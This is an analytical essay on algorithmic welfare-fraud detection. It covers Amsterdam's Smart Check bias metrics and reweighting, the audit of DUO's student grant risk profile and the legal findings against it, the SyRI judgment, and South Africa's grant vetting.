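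The model was also not very accurate. It was wrong 33% of the time, whereas picking non-Dutch applicants from this dataset at random would have been wrong 40% of the time.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that a needless investigation harms the person investigated and that no group should carry more of that burden than another. It rejected the false discovery rate because that measure mainly reflects how efficiently the model selects people.

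The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a general guide for its developers, contains a decision tree from the University of Chicago that can lead to the same choice. Developers first decide whether they care about unequal selection or unequal errors. If they care about errors, they decide whether they trust the labels, and then whether the model's interventions hurt or help people. If the interventions can hurt people, developers then decide whose risk of error matters, and choosing everyone in the group leads to the false positive share.

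The step about labels deserved more attention in this case. The handbook suggests that developers can trust the labels in most datasets, and recommends counterfactual fairness when they can't. Amsterdam knew that its labels were subjective. A false positive share calculated from them shows how often the model's flags differed from a caseworker's judgment, and only indirectly how often the model burdened an innocent person.

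Equal false positive shares can also leave innocent people in one group more likely to be wrongly flagged than those in another, because a group with a higher base rate has fewer innocent members. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share in the table above to 13.70% without changing the base rates, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of a wrong flag, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant. This would hardly matter in live use. With base rates of, say, 7% and 5%, equal false positive shares would leave the false positive rates only about 2% apart. The city's choice was therefore reasonable for ordinary applicants, but less so for the data on which it trained the model.

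### How the city tried to remove the bias

For the trial, the team ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-investigated those it flagged. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

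The team responded by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose the data contained 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 people with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them labelled the same way. If the label had nothing to do with nationality, each group would have 50 such cases. The standard method sets the weights by dividing the expected number of cases by the actual number.

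| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Weight if investigation-worthy | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50/60 = 0.83 |
| Weight if not | 50/60 = 0.83 | 50/40 = 1.25 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, and features that happen to reveal nationality improve the model's predictions much less. Amsterdam moved the weights in these directions. Weighting corrects the original difference between the groups if it came from prejudiced caseworkers, but if the difference was real, the model learns something false for the sake of a more equal outcome.

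The correction worked on the city's chosen measure. The false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationalities became almost the same, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closed. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, probably because the non-Dutch applicants whom the model still flagged were clearer cases. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and this difference grew too. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis.

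Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, worried that reweighting by nationality might leave a bias against women with a migration background, and that correcting that might leave a bias against these women in certain neighbourhoods. Each further division makes the groups smaller and the bias harder to detect.

### Does improving one metric always worsen another?

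Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to whack-a-mole. It says that whenever base rates differ between groups, reducing the gap in false positive rates is mathematically guaranteed to increase the gap in false discovery rates, selection rates or both.

That claim is stronger than the mathematics supports. Chouldechova proved only that an imperfect model cannot eliminate the gaps in false discovery, true positive and false positive rates all at once, though all three gaps can still shrink.

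The first model's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had left the results for Dutch applicants unchanged and had flagged non-Dutch applicants at the same rates, 209 per 1,000 correctly and 137 per 1,000 wrongly.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, first model | Non-Dutch, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 39.6% |
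| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 34.0% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% | 35.0% |

Three of the gaps disappear, and no gap widens. The gap in false positive rates falls from 18 points to 8, and the gap in true positive rates from 15 to 9.

However, nobody should want this model, because its flags on non-Dutch applicants would be right 60% of the time in a group where 60% warranted investigation anyway. Selecting applicants from that group at random would work about as well. This model is more equal but less useful, whereas a more accurate one could narrow the gaps without becoming less useful. Lighthouse is right that Amsterdam's reweighting narrowed one gap and widened another, but that resulted from this particular fix, not from the theorem.

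### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse reports that the pilot ran from June to August, while the city says it started in April.

The bias by nationality had reversed, so the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It sent more people to investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were barely more likely to be correct. Lighthouse suspects that the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, because the model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases merited investigation. Raising the threshold would have been simple, but the new biases were harder to explain.

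Some of these gaps may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men (80) and 12.2% of the women (about 98). A model that was equally likely to wrongly flag men and women would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The true shares may have been higher or lower, but a pilot of this size was unlikely to give a firm answer for every group.

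The City of Amsterdam's project overview describes the pilot more favourably. The city's evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is difficult to reconcile with Lighthouse's findings. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two methods were not compared over the same period. The city's claim of fewer false positives therefore calls for some caution.

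In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, explained that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team would have liked about another year of testing. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and the council accepted his decision the following April. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

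### The Participation Council's objection

The Participation Council advised against the model long before the pilot. This advisory body had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients, who were the people most likely to face the model, and advocates and others who represented them. City staff presented Smart Check to the Council in late 2021, and in March 2022 it replied that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

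It gave three main reasons. It considered some of the variables discriminatory, particularly year of birth. It thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. And it objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The first of these concerns discrimination, and the city acted on it by removing age and reducing the number of variables. The third is close to the legal requirement that people be able to foresee how the authorities will use their data, though a lack of democratic debate does not by itself make a system unlawful. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. She felt the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

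The Council called the use of the algorithm "disproportionate", and its second reason can be restated in terms of Article 8 of the European Convention. Hardly anyone would have disputed the aim, so the city would have had to show that the model was necessary and proportionate, given the intrusion on everyone whose data it used.

The 3% figure seems plausible. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of beneficiaries, and more than half of the investigations of applications found nothing, which would leave roughly 3%. The two figures may not cover the same people, however. Error rates that look tolerable when half of the cases merit investigation can produce mostly wrong flags when so few do. If 30 of 1,000 applicants had committed fraud and the model had the error rates it showed for Dutch applicants in the first table, it would catch 13 of the 30 and wrongly flag about 251 other applicants. This example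 probably overstates the problem, because the table seems to describe people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, and ordinary applicants should get lower scores.

But a low rate of fraud does not prove that screening is disproportionate, because the same argument would apply to the caseworkers, who also looked through every application to find the same few cases. The model mostly used information the city already held, such as income, assets, housing situation and earlier benefits. A judge would probably ask what Smart Check added to the intrusion and what it achieved in return.

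In its Algorithm Register entry, the city compared the model with the existing process. It argued that the model was proportionate because it could identify the right applications better than staff could, and so would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. The pilot tested this prediction. If Lighthouse is right that investigations increased and the flags were hardly more reliable, the case for proportionality failed by the city's own standard, but if the city's evaluation is right, the case held at least in part. Whether the model was proportionate therefore depends on the statistics, and a better pilot would have helped to settle the question.

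Even a successful pilot would not have tested alternatives outside the existing process. One of IJmker's colleagues on the city council, for instance, suggested hiring more people to talk to applicants. Members of the Participation Council pointed to the burden of documenting every change in their circumstances, and reducing that burden might have prevented some honest mistakes. Nobody seems to have compared such measures with the model.

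No court ruled on Smart Check. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), a court in The Hague found in 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, did not strike a fair balance with privacy. It is uncertain whether a court would have reached the same conclusion about Smart Check, since it used fewer kinds of data and the city disclosed far more about it.

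### Could the city's own process have raised the question?

On paper, Amsterdam did consider whether it should build the model at all. *The Fairness Handbook* warns developers about the "solutionist trap", which is overestimating what technology can solve. It tells them to consider, before building anything, which other solutions exist, why those were not enough, and why the problem needs AI. The city also carried out a human rights impact assessment and a data protection assessment, and itself asked the Participation Council for advice.

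The team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not correct the bias, but there was apparently no similar condition for cancelling it if it proved unnecessary. When the Council objected to the whole idea, the developers treated its advice as a list of improvements, removed some variables and carried on. De Koning doubted that the Council would ever have approved, saying there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system.

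De Zwart raised necessity again in early November 2023, this time as a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. He recommended ending the use of Smart Check because it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and because the city had not shown that it was necessary or useful enough to justify that risk. Groot Wassink stopped the project later that month, but he gave discrimination as the reason. If the analysis had shown no bias, the city might well have continued without answering the Council's main objection.

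So the city's own experts could have raised the same points as the human rights inquiry, but the inquiry would have required the city to justify the model before using it, whatever the bias tests showed. An advisory body could only ask for that justification.

### The caseworkers were biased too

While developing the model, the city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few public bodies do. It found that they were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals. When the project ended, these caseworkers again decided which applicants to investigate, a drawback of stopping that the Council's advice did not address.

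Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this troubling. He regarded the city's choice as "a bit like no decision", because many of de Zwart's criticisms applied equally to the caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Amsterdam's executive had made a similar argument in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (October 2023), a reply to the city's audit office. The executive called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary, and argued that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

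There is a serious argument against treating the end of Smart Check as a victory for equal treatment. An applicant has the same right not to suffer discrimination whether a caseworker or a model selects her. A model also applies the same formula to everyone, and its owner can test it on thousands of cases and adjust it. But the first version of Smart Check was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. In the pilot, the corrected version showed biases that nobody had predicted, so the city could measure bias but could not yet control it.

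The city could also have responded to biased caseworkers by training them, having a second person check their referrals, or selecting some applications at random to see what the caseworkers were missing. Some critics reject automated selection altogether, and Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations.

When asked about discrimination by caseworkers under the old system, Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, replied that the Council had always said it was there. The bias test gave her complaint some quantitative support, although few people would have guessed the direction of the bias for nationality. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

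## Dutch student grant checks: a statistical audit and a rights analysis of one system

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, scored students for more than ten years without measuring how the scores affected any ethnic group, whereas Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias before relying on it. In 2024 a foundation audited DUO's system statistically and Amnesty International analysed it under human rights law, so the two methods can be compared on the same facts.

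Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some students claim it while still living at home. The difference is now €2,300 a year, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* describes how a change in the law lowered the standard of proof and let DUO fine students, send inspectors to their homes unannounced and question their neighbours. DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

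### How DUO chose whom to visit

Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the foundation's first report, sets out the formula:

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃).

R₁ depended on the type of education. It was 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two upper levels, 1.0 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. R₂ combined age with distance from the parents' home, and was higher for students who were young or lived close by. R₃ reflected how long the student had lived away from home and any mismatch between two official records of the student's age. If R₂ and R₃ added up to 60, a student at one of the two lower vocational levels would score 72 and a student at a research university would score 48.

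The system applied a fixed set of rules and used no machine learning. Officials chose the criteria in 2010 based on experience and common sense. They derived the weights from data on 934 students, but nobody recorded how they selected those students. If they chose students who already looked suspicious, the weights would reflect those suspicions.

DUO employees then worked through a list for each region, roughly from highest score to lowest, and decided whom to visit. They skipped couples, single parents and student houses. They were instructed to look for students registered near their parents, with a family with small children, or in a home with less than 12 square metres per resident. A student's distance from their parents therefore affected both the risk score and the employees' selection. In 2014, students registered in the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the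 average, but were 8.3 times as likely as average to be selected for a visit.

### What the audit measured

In June 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had defended against DUO had a migration background. The minister suspended the risk profile, and DUO hired Algorithm Audit to investigate.

DUO kept no data on students' origins, and the auditors refused to guess them from postcodes because students do not necessarily resemble their neighbours. Algorithm Audit's first report therefore left the question of migration background open. The consultancy PwC, which worked for the ministry, did use postcode data but could conclude only that equal treatment was not certain.

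Statistics Netherlands supplied the missing data in May 2024. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used figures on more than 300,000 students from five different years. The auditors saw only totals for 1,401 groups, rounded to the nearest ten. Students counted as having a migration background if they or a parent were born outside the Netherlands.

The most complete figures are for 2014, when 248,650 students received the grant. Students with a non-European migration background made up 22% of recipients, 36% of those with a high-risk score, 63% of those selected for a visit and 86% of those DUO found to be misusing the grant. These shares give the following rates.

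| | Non-European background | All other recipients |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk score | 28% | 14% |
| Selected for a visit | 3.2% | 0.53% |
| Visited, no misuse found (false positive share) | 1.3% | 0.44% |
| Visits that found no misuse (false discovery rate) | 40% | 83% |
| Misuse found, as a share of the group | 2.0% | 0.09% |

The score doubled the chance of being marked as high risk, and employees' choices then roughly tripled the disparity. In 2019 the score did not disadvantage students with a non-European background overall, partly because DUO often lacked their parents' addresses and put these students in an "unknown" category. They were still 3.6 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be selected for a visit, so an audit of the formula alone would have missed most of the problem.

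The auditors found no sign that individual employees were prejudiced, but they did not investigate what caused the disparity in manual selection. The lists showed students' names. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, PwC reported that it was already known in 2010 that employees mainly picked vocational students with "a non-Dutch-sounding last name".

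As in Amsterdam, different measures lead to different conclusions. Students with a non-European background were three times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse, but visits to them were also much more likely to find misuse. Someone who looked only at the false discovery rate might conclude that DUO should have visited these students even more.

That conclusion would depend on DUO's findings being right, and there is reason to doubt them. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that DUO lost one in four of the court cases students brought, and that it sometimes withdrew a grant based on just a few conversations with neighbours.

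Algorithm Audit's claim that excessive checking explains most of the large number of misuse findings in this group is only partly convincing. These students were about 22 times as likely as other recipients to be found misusing the grant. The extra visits explain a factor of about six, and the remaining factor of 3.6 comes from the higher share of visits that found misuse. That higher share might reflect real differences in misuse, better-targeted visits or findings based on weaker evidence. The auditors say the data cannot show whether students with a migration background misuse the grant more often.

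### Did the criteria predict misuse?

The auditors could not answer this question from the visits, because DUO had used the criteria to choose whom to visit. They instead used two random samples that DUO had checked in 2014 and 2017. For each pair of categories, A and B, they tested the hypothesis that the misuse rates were equal (p_A = p_B) against the alternative that A's was higher (p_A > p_B). They called a difference significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

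Merging their categories makes the pattern easier to see.

| Misuse rate | 2014: 387 students of all types | 2017: 293 vocational students |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Vocational 7.4%, higher education 2.8% | Lower levels 7.5%, upper levels 2.9% |
| Age | Under 21 0.7%, 21 and over 5.2% | Under 21 5.4%, 21 and over 2.4% |
| Distance from parents | Under 5 km 14.1%, further away 1.2% | Under 5 km 1.1%, further away 5.0% |

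The only significant difference by education was between students at the upper vocational levels and those at research universities in 2014, and its significance depends on the test used. The auditors' Z-test gives a p-value of about 0.04, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.09. For age, the 2014 pattern was the opposite of what DUO had assumed. The auditors concluded that neither criterion had enough statistical support.

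The evidence for using distance was stronger. In 2014 several differences between distance categories were significant, which the auditors considered enough to support using distance if DUO defined the categories more precisely. But none of the differences was significant in 2017, or among the vocational students in the 2014 sample. This matters because from 2015 new students in higher education no longer received the grant, and nearly everyone DUO still checked was a vocational student. DUO considered changing the profile then but did not.

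The samples contained only 14 and 11 cases of misuse, too few to show that education and age were useless for predicting it. If the true misuse rates were 7.4% for vocational students and 2.8% for the rest, a study would need nearly 300 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but the 2014 sample included only 68 vocational students.

Algorithm Audit nevertheless calls the checks effective, because they found misuse in 39% of cases in 2014, compared with 3.6% in the random sample. Most of that difference probably came from the employees' choices, since only 14% of students in the two highest risk categories in the random sample had misused the grant. In 2017 that share was 1.8%, lower than the 4.9% among everyone else.

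The Addendum also tested whether the criteria were proxies for migration background. In 2014, 63% of recipients at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13% at research universities. The share was more than 40% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode, and 11% among those who lived over 50 kilometres away. Age had the opposite effect, because recipients with a non-European background tended to be older and the profile gave older students lower scores, but this did not cancel out the effect of the other two criteria. Distance, the best-supported criterion, was also a strong proxy for migration background.

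DUO could have looked for such patterns without waiting for data on origins. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), the research paper that followed the audit, describes a method for detecting bias without demographic data. The paper presents the method's result as a starting point for discussion among experts, because a statistical pattern does not show whether the difference in treatment is wrong.

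### What the legal analyses found

The first audit report left open whether DUO had discriminated, calling this a legal question. Amnesty International took up that question in November 2024, using the official reports, court documents, and interviews with five former students and ten lawyers. It relied on the audit to show that neutral-looking criteria had put students with a non-European background at a disadvantage, and then asked whether DUO had an objective justification.

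It concluded that DUO had none. DUO had never substantiated or evaluated the profile, and had not considered the stigma of singling out particular groups for investigation. The European Court of Human Rights requires "very weighty reasons" for differences in treatment based on race. Amnesty International infers that neutral criteria with unequal effects by race almost always amount to indirect discrimination.

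The legal concept of indirect discrimination would have helped DUO much earlier. After the childcare benefits scandal, DUO checked whether its profile discriminated directly and correctly found that the profile did not use origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that anyone had considered indirect discrimination. A statistician could have tested for unequal effects without knowing the legal term, but DUO did not ask for such a test in its review.

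Amnesty also looked at what happened to students after the visit. The lower standard of proof made wrongful accusations more likely, and the secrecy around the profile made it hard for students to challenge their selection. A medical student Amnesty interviewed, whom it calls Karima, missed the six-week deadline for an appeal. The Addendum found that objections to DUO's decisions succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin. This suggests equal treatment, but it does not show whether the procedure was fair to anyone.

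The Dutch data protection authority published its own findings on November 11, 2024. It concluded that DUO had distinguished between students using criteria with no objective justification, and that this made DUO's processing of their data unlawful under Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Amnesty agreed with the result but criticised the reasoning, because the authority had not fully tested each criterion against the protected grounds and the requirements for justification.

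Two weeks earlier, in October 2024, a district court had gone further and annulled DUO's decision to withdraw a student's grant, because a discriminatory profile had led to the student's selection. According to the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, the court ruled that evidence from an indirectly discriminatory process was invalid, so a student can win without proving that she lived away from home. No fairness metric works this way, because a correctly flagged student counts as a success.

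### Repayment and compensation

The government responded with two schemes. In November 2024 it announced €61 million for more than 10,000 students, to reverse DUO's decisions and repay the fines and grants DUO had taken from them. In 2026 it set aside another €80 million for damages, including for harm to students' mental health.

Under the second scheme, about 10,000 students who were fined or had to repay part of their grant can receive €2,000 each. Another 12,000 who were visited by inspectors but faced no financial consequences can receive €500 each. If all accept, these payments will total about €26 million. Half of the €80 million is for running the scheme, and €4 million is for legal help. Students who think they lost more can ask for an individual assessment, so the process may last until 2030.

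The minister, Rianne Letschert, accepted that some of the money would go to students who had misused the grant, but she considered the state liable because the evidence against them was unlawful. The 12,000 others are roughly the false positives in the audit. Under the scheme, a needless home visit counts as a harm even if the student loses no money.

### Can a statistical link justify unequal treatment?

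In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, the government gave a statistical reason for rejecting education as a criterion. It cited the audit and said that type of education was not relevant enough to misuse to justify the distinction. That reason might not hold with a larger sample. If data on 1,000 students had shown that vocational students misuse the grant more often, the government would have had to find another objection or accept the criterion.

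Amnesty International's 2026 report *Automating Suspicion* argues that profiling selects people because they resemble a group, even when nothing they have done points to fraud. It criticises treating random samples as the truth about who commits fraud and relying on statistics to prove that a profile does not discriminate. It also warns against confusing accurate prediction with effective policy. On this view, even a strong correlation does not settle the main question of why a particular student should bear the burden of an investigation.

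Algorithm Audit treats statistical support as one of several conditions that a distinction must meet. Its first report says that a distinction must also be suitable, necessary and proportionate, and that even a lawful distinction may be socially undesirable. The report gives level of education as an example, and recommends that DUO decide in advance which distinctions it finds acceptable.

The two organisations therefore disagree less than it seems. Both reject the use of education, and neither treats a statistically significant result as decisive. Requiring a substantive reason for the correlation would be a further safeguard. There is such a reason for distance, since a student registered two streets from her parents can easily keep sleeping at home. It is much harder to explain why studying hairdressing instead of law should make someone more likely to lie about an address.

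But a good explanation can't replace evidence either. The explanation for distance applies as much to vocational students as to anyone, yet the 2017 sample showed no link among them. Even in the 2014 sample, about 86% of students who lived within five kilometres of their parents were entitled to the grant. Distance might be enough reason to check the paperwork more closely, but not to make an unannounced visit.

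Dutch courts have been more permissive than Amnesty. The Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for benefit disputes, has allowed authorities to use risk profiles under certain conditions. It accepted that experience and objective criteria could justify limiting a search for undeclared foreign assets to benefit recipients of non-Dutch origin with a certain age and holiday pattern. But it required very weighty reasons for singling out people from one country of birth. The claim that statistics can never help to justify a profile is therefore hard to defend as a description of Dutch law, though Amnesty could still be right about what the law ought to be.

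There is also a practical argument against giving up profiles. Random selection would spread the burden equally, but it would subject more people to needless checks, including more people from the group that DUO had treated unfairly. At the 2014 rates, DUO would have to check about 2,800 students at random to find 100 who were misusing the grant, and about 2,700 would have done nothing wrong. If 22% of these had a non-European background, about 590 needless checks would fall on this group. DUO's actual process needed about 260 checks to find 100 cases. About 130 would find nothing, including about 60 on students with a non-European background.

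This comparison makes two doubtful assumptions, that DUO's findings of misuse were correct and that it had to find a fixed number of cases. DUO could accept finding fewer cases, or start with something less intrusive, such as a letter asking for proof of rent. A proportionality test would require DUO to consider these options and to weigh the stigma of a profile that repeatedly sends inspectors to the same communities, which the number of visits does not capture.

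So a profile like DUO's needs a statistical link between each criterion and misuse, because a criterion that does not predict misuse is not suitable for finding it. That link is not enough to justify the profile, particularly when the criterion is a proxy for origin. Education and age failed the first requirement for lack of evidence. Distance had some support in 2014, but DUO had not tested it among the students it was still checking after 2015 or compared it with less intrusive methods.

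### Vocational students and the list of protected grounds

The profile would have given the same score to two vocational students of the same age who lived equally close to their parents, one of Dutch origin and the other with Moroccan parents. Both would have received a higher score because of their type of education, but only the student with Moroccan parents could complain of indirect discrimination based on race.

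An auditor can compare any groups for which data exist. Algorithm Audit measured selection by education, age and distance as well as by migration background, without needing a law to determine which differences mattered. Discrimination law, by contrast, usually starts with a list of protected grounds. The Dutch government told parliament that type of education falls outside the country's Equal Treatment Act, which covers only the characteristics it names.

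Zuiderveen Borgesius notes in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2022) that algorithms can sort people by characteristics no statute protects, such as their web browser or house number, and that this can still be unfair if it reinforces social inequality. According to *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025), EU law does not protect socio-economic status as such. In a 2019 comparison, 10 of the 27 member states had related grounds in their national law, such as social origin, property or economic situation.

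Human rights treaties are more open. Their lists of protected grounds often include social origin and property, and end with "other status", which lets courts recognise grounds the drafters did not name. Amnesty used this broader framework to argue that DUO had also discriminated based on socio-economic status. It pointed out that people with a vocational education in the Netherlands are worse off in income, health, life expectancy and political representation, and that labelling them as likely cheats adds to the stigma. It raised a similar concern about the instruction to look for homes with little space per resident, which is more likely to affect poorer students.

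The rights analysis added this, but it is less well supported than the finding on race. Type of education is an imperfect measure of class, as some vocational students come from wealthy families and some university students from poor ones. An open list also gives judges more discretion over whether a characteristic counts as a status and how strictly to review its use, so students and agencies cannot easily predict the outcome.

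Legislators could settle the question by naming socio-economic status as a protected ground. Legal Theory Blog's *Hacker & Borgesius on Automated Poverty* (2026) describes a paper by the legal scholars Philipp Hacker and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius on the arguments for and against doing so in EU law. In one of their examples, a state uses automated systems to look for welfare fraud among the poor while paying less attention to tax avoidance by the rich. Comparing error rates among benefit recipients would not reveal that choice, because the rich are not in the dataset.

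The two scholars also sketch how a ban could work, with appropriate exceptions. A ban would need exceptions because governments often have good reason to treat people differently according to their means. A grant for students from poor families does this, and a lender has to consider whether a borrower can repay. Status is also harder to define than sex or country of birth, since income changes from year to year and has no natural threshold.

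A further audit could test Amnesty's argument about class. Algorithm Audit obtained data on country of birth and origin, but not on parents' income. Comparing scores and visits across income groups, both overall and among students of the same origin, would show whether DUO's profile disproportionately affected poorer students.

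## Two welfare systems struck down without a comparison of groups

The case against DUO depended on statistics about students' origins. Courts in The Hague and Pretoria ruled against two other welfare systems without having any error rates for different groups. The Dutch system, SyRI, linked government databases to look for possible fraud, and its secrecy was one of the main reasons the court ruled against it. The South African system, which decides who receives a small monthly grant, turned away people who were entitled to the money.

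### How SyRI worked

SyRI stands for Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication". The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies could ask the minister of social affairs to run it for a joint project. The law let them combine 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts and education.

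1. The participating bodies sent their files to a processing agency, which replaced names and addresses with codes.
2. The agency ran a risk model, which gave points for each warning sign. Rarer signs earned more points, and anyone above a fixed cut-off became a potential hit.
3. The agency decoded the hits and passed them to government inspectors, who decided which ones deserved an investigation.
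4. The minister issued a risk report on each of those people. The authorities could keep it for up to two years.

One warning sign was having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time. The authorities had no duty to tell individuals that SyRI had processed their data. People could ask whether a risk report about them existed, but they would first have to suspect that it did.

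### Why the Dutch court ruled against it

Several civil rights groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The court examined the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention.

Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life but disagreed about how seriously. The court held that a risk report significantly affected the person it described even if no investigation or penalty followed, partly because police and prosecutors could ask for the report.

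The court accepted the state's aim of combating fraud, and nobody contested the state's figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants objected that SyRI had produced no results and that stricter checks on new applications would work better. The court replied that the state did not have to prove beforehand that the system was effective, a lower standard than critics applied to Amsterdam's welfare model. It did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to be a proper legal basis, because it found the safeguards inadequate anyway.

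The court struck down the system because of the missing safeguards. The legislation did not disclose the warning signs, the type of algorithm or how the inspectors had validated the model. As a result, people named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and others could not check whether the authorities had been right to use their data.

Projects also began without independent review. Each participating body judged whether its own data were necessary, but no outsider considered what the combined files would reveal. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The state had assessed the privacy risks of the legislation once, before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, but did not assess those of individual projects.

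The court held that, because of these failings together, the legislation did not strike a fair balance, and it declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the state did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

The ruling was limited in scope. The court left in place the authorities' general power to share data. It said that using risk profiles did not in itself violate Article 8, and it refused to order the state to disclose its models or destroy the data. It also did not decide whether SyRI breached specific data protection rules or the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

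### What secrecy prevented the court from deciding

The state kept the model secret because people who knew the warning signs could change their behaviour to avoid them. This is a reasonable concern, but the state did not let the judges examine the model either. The state said that SyRI used a "simple decision tree", the claimants alleged deep learning, and the court could not check who was right. The court worked on the assumption that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation allowed it.

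The claimants also argued that SyRI discriminated. Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, supported them in a brief to the court, as *Briefly Noted* (2020) reports. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants said that searching those districts would uncover more irregularities there, which would seem to confirm the districts' bad reputation.

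The court answered that targeting such districts was not necessarily disproportionate, but it saw a real risk that the model would make biased links with low socio-economic status or a migration background. It could not tell whether the state had dealt with that risk, so it did not find that SyRI had discriminated, but it counted the inability to check as another reason the safeguards were insufficient.

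A bias audit without data on a group can't determine whether a system is biased against that group, so the first audit of DUO reached no conclusion about migration background. In a human rights case, the state has to justify its interference with a right, so missing evidence can count against the state.

The court objected to a lack of insight into the model without other safeguards to compensate for it, so the ruling does not mean that governments must publish their fraud models. A confidential review by an independent body, which could have included a bias audit, might have been such a safeguard. But an audit would not have informed anyone about a risk report or limited the data the authorities could combine.

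An auditor with access to the model's results would also have had to choose the right population. For example, if two districts had 10,000 residents each and the authorities ran SyRI only in the first, it might flag 2% of people with a migration background there and 2% of everyone else.

| | Migration background | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of the first district | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Flagged there | 120 (2%) | 80 (2%) |
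| Residents of both districts | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Flagged across both | 120 (1.5%) | 80 (0.67%) |

SyRI satisfies statistical parity within the first district, but across both districts it flags people with a migration background more than twice as often as other people. A good fairness researcher would probably have made both comparisons if the state had released the figures.

### How South Africa vetted grant applicants

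The South African government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It began at 350 rand a month and is now 370 rand, or about US$23. About 8 million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes the vetting process. From April 2022, people could apply for the grant only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) compared their details with government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and home affairs. It also asked banks how much money had entered each applicant's account that month. If the deposits came to more than R624, SASSA refused the grant, whatever the money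 was for. Applicants could appeal online but could not submit new evidence.

The checks therefore excluded people whose names remained in a database after a job or course had ended. They also excluded people who had received a one-off gift or were holding money for a relative. Others had no smartphone or internet connection and could not easily apply.

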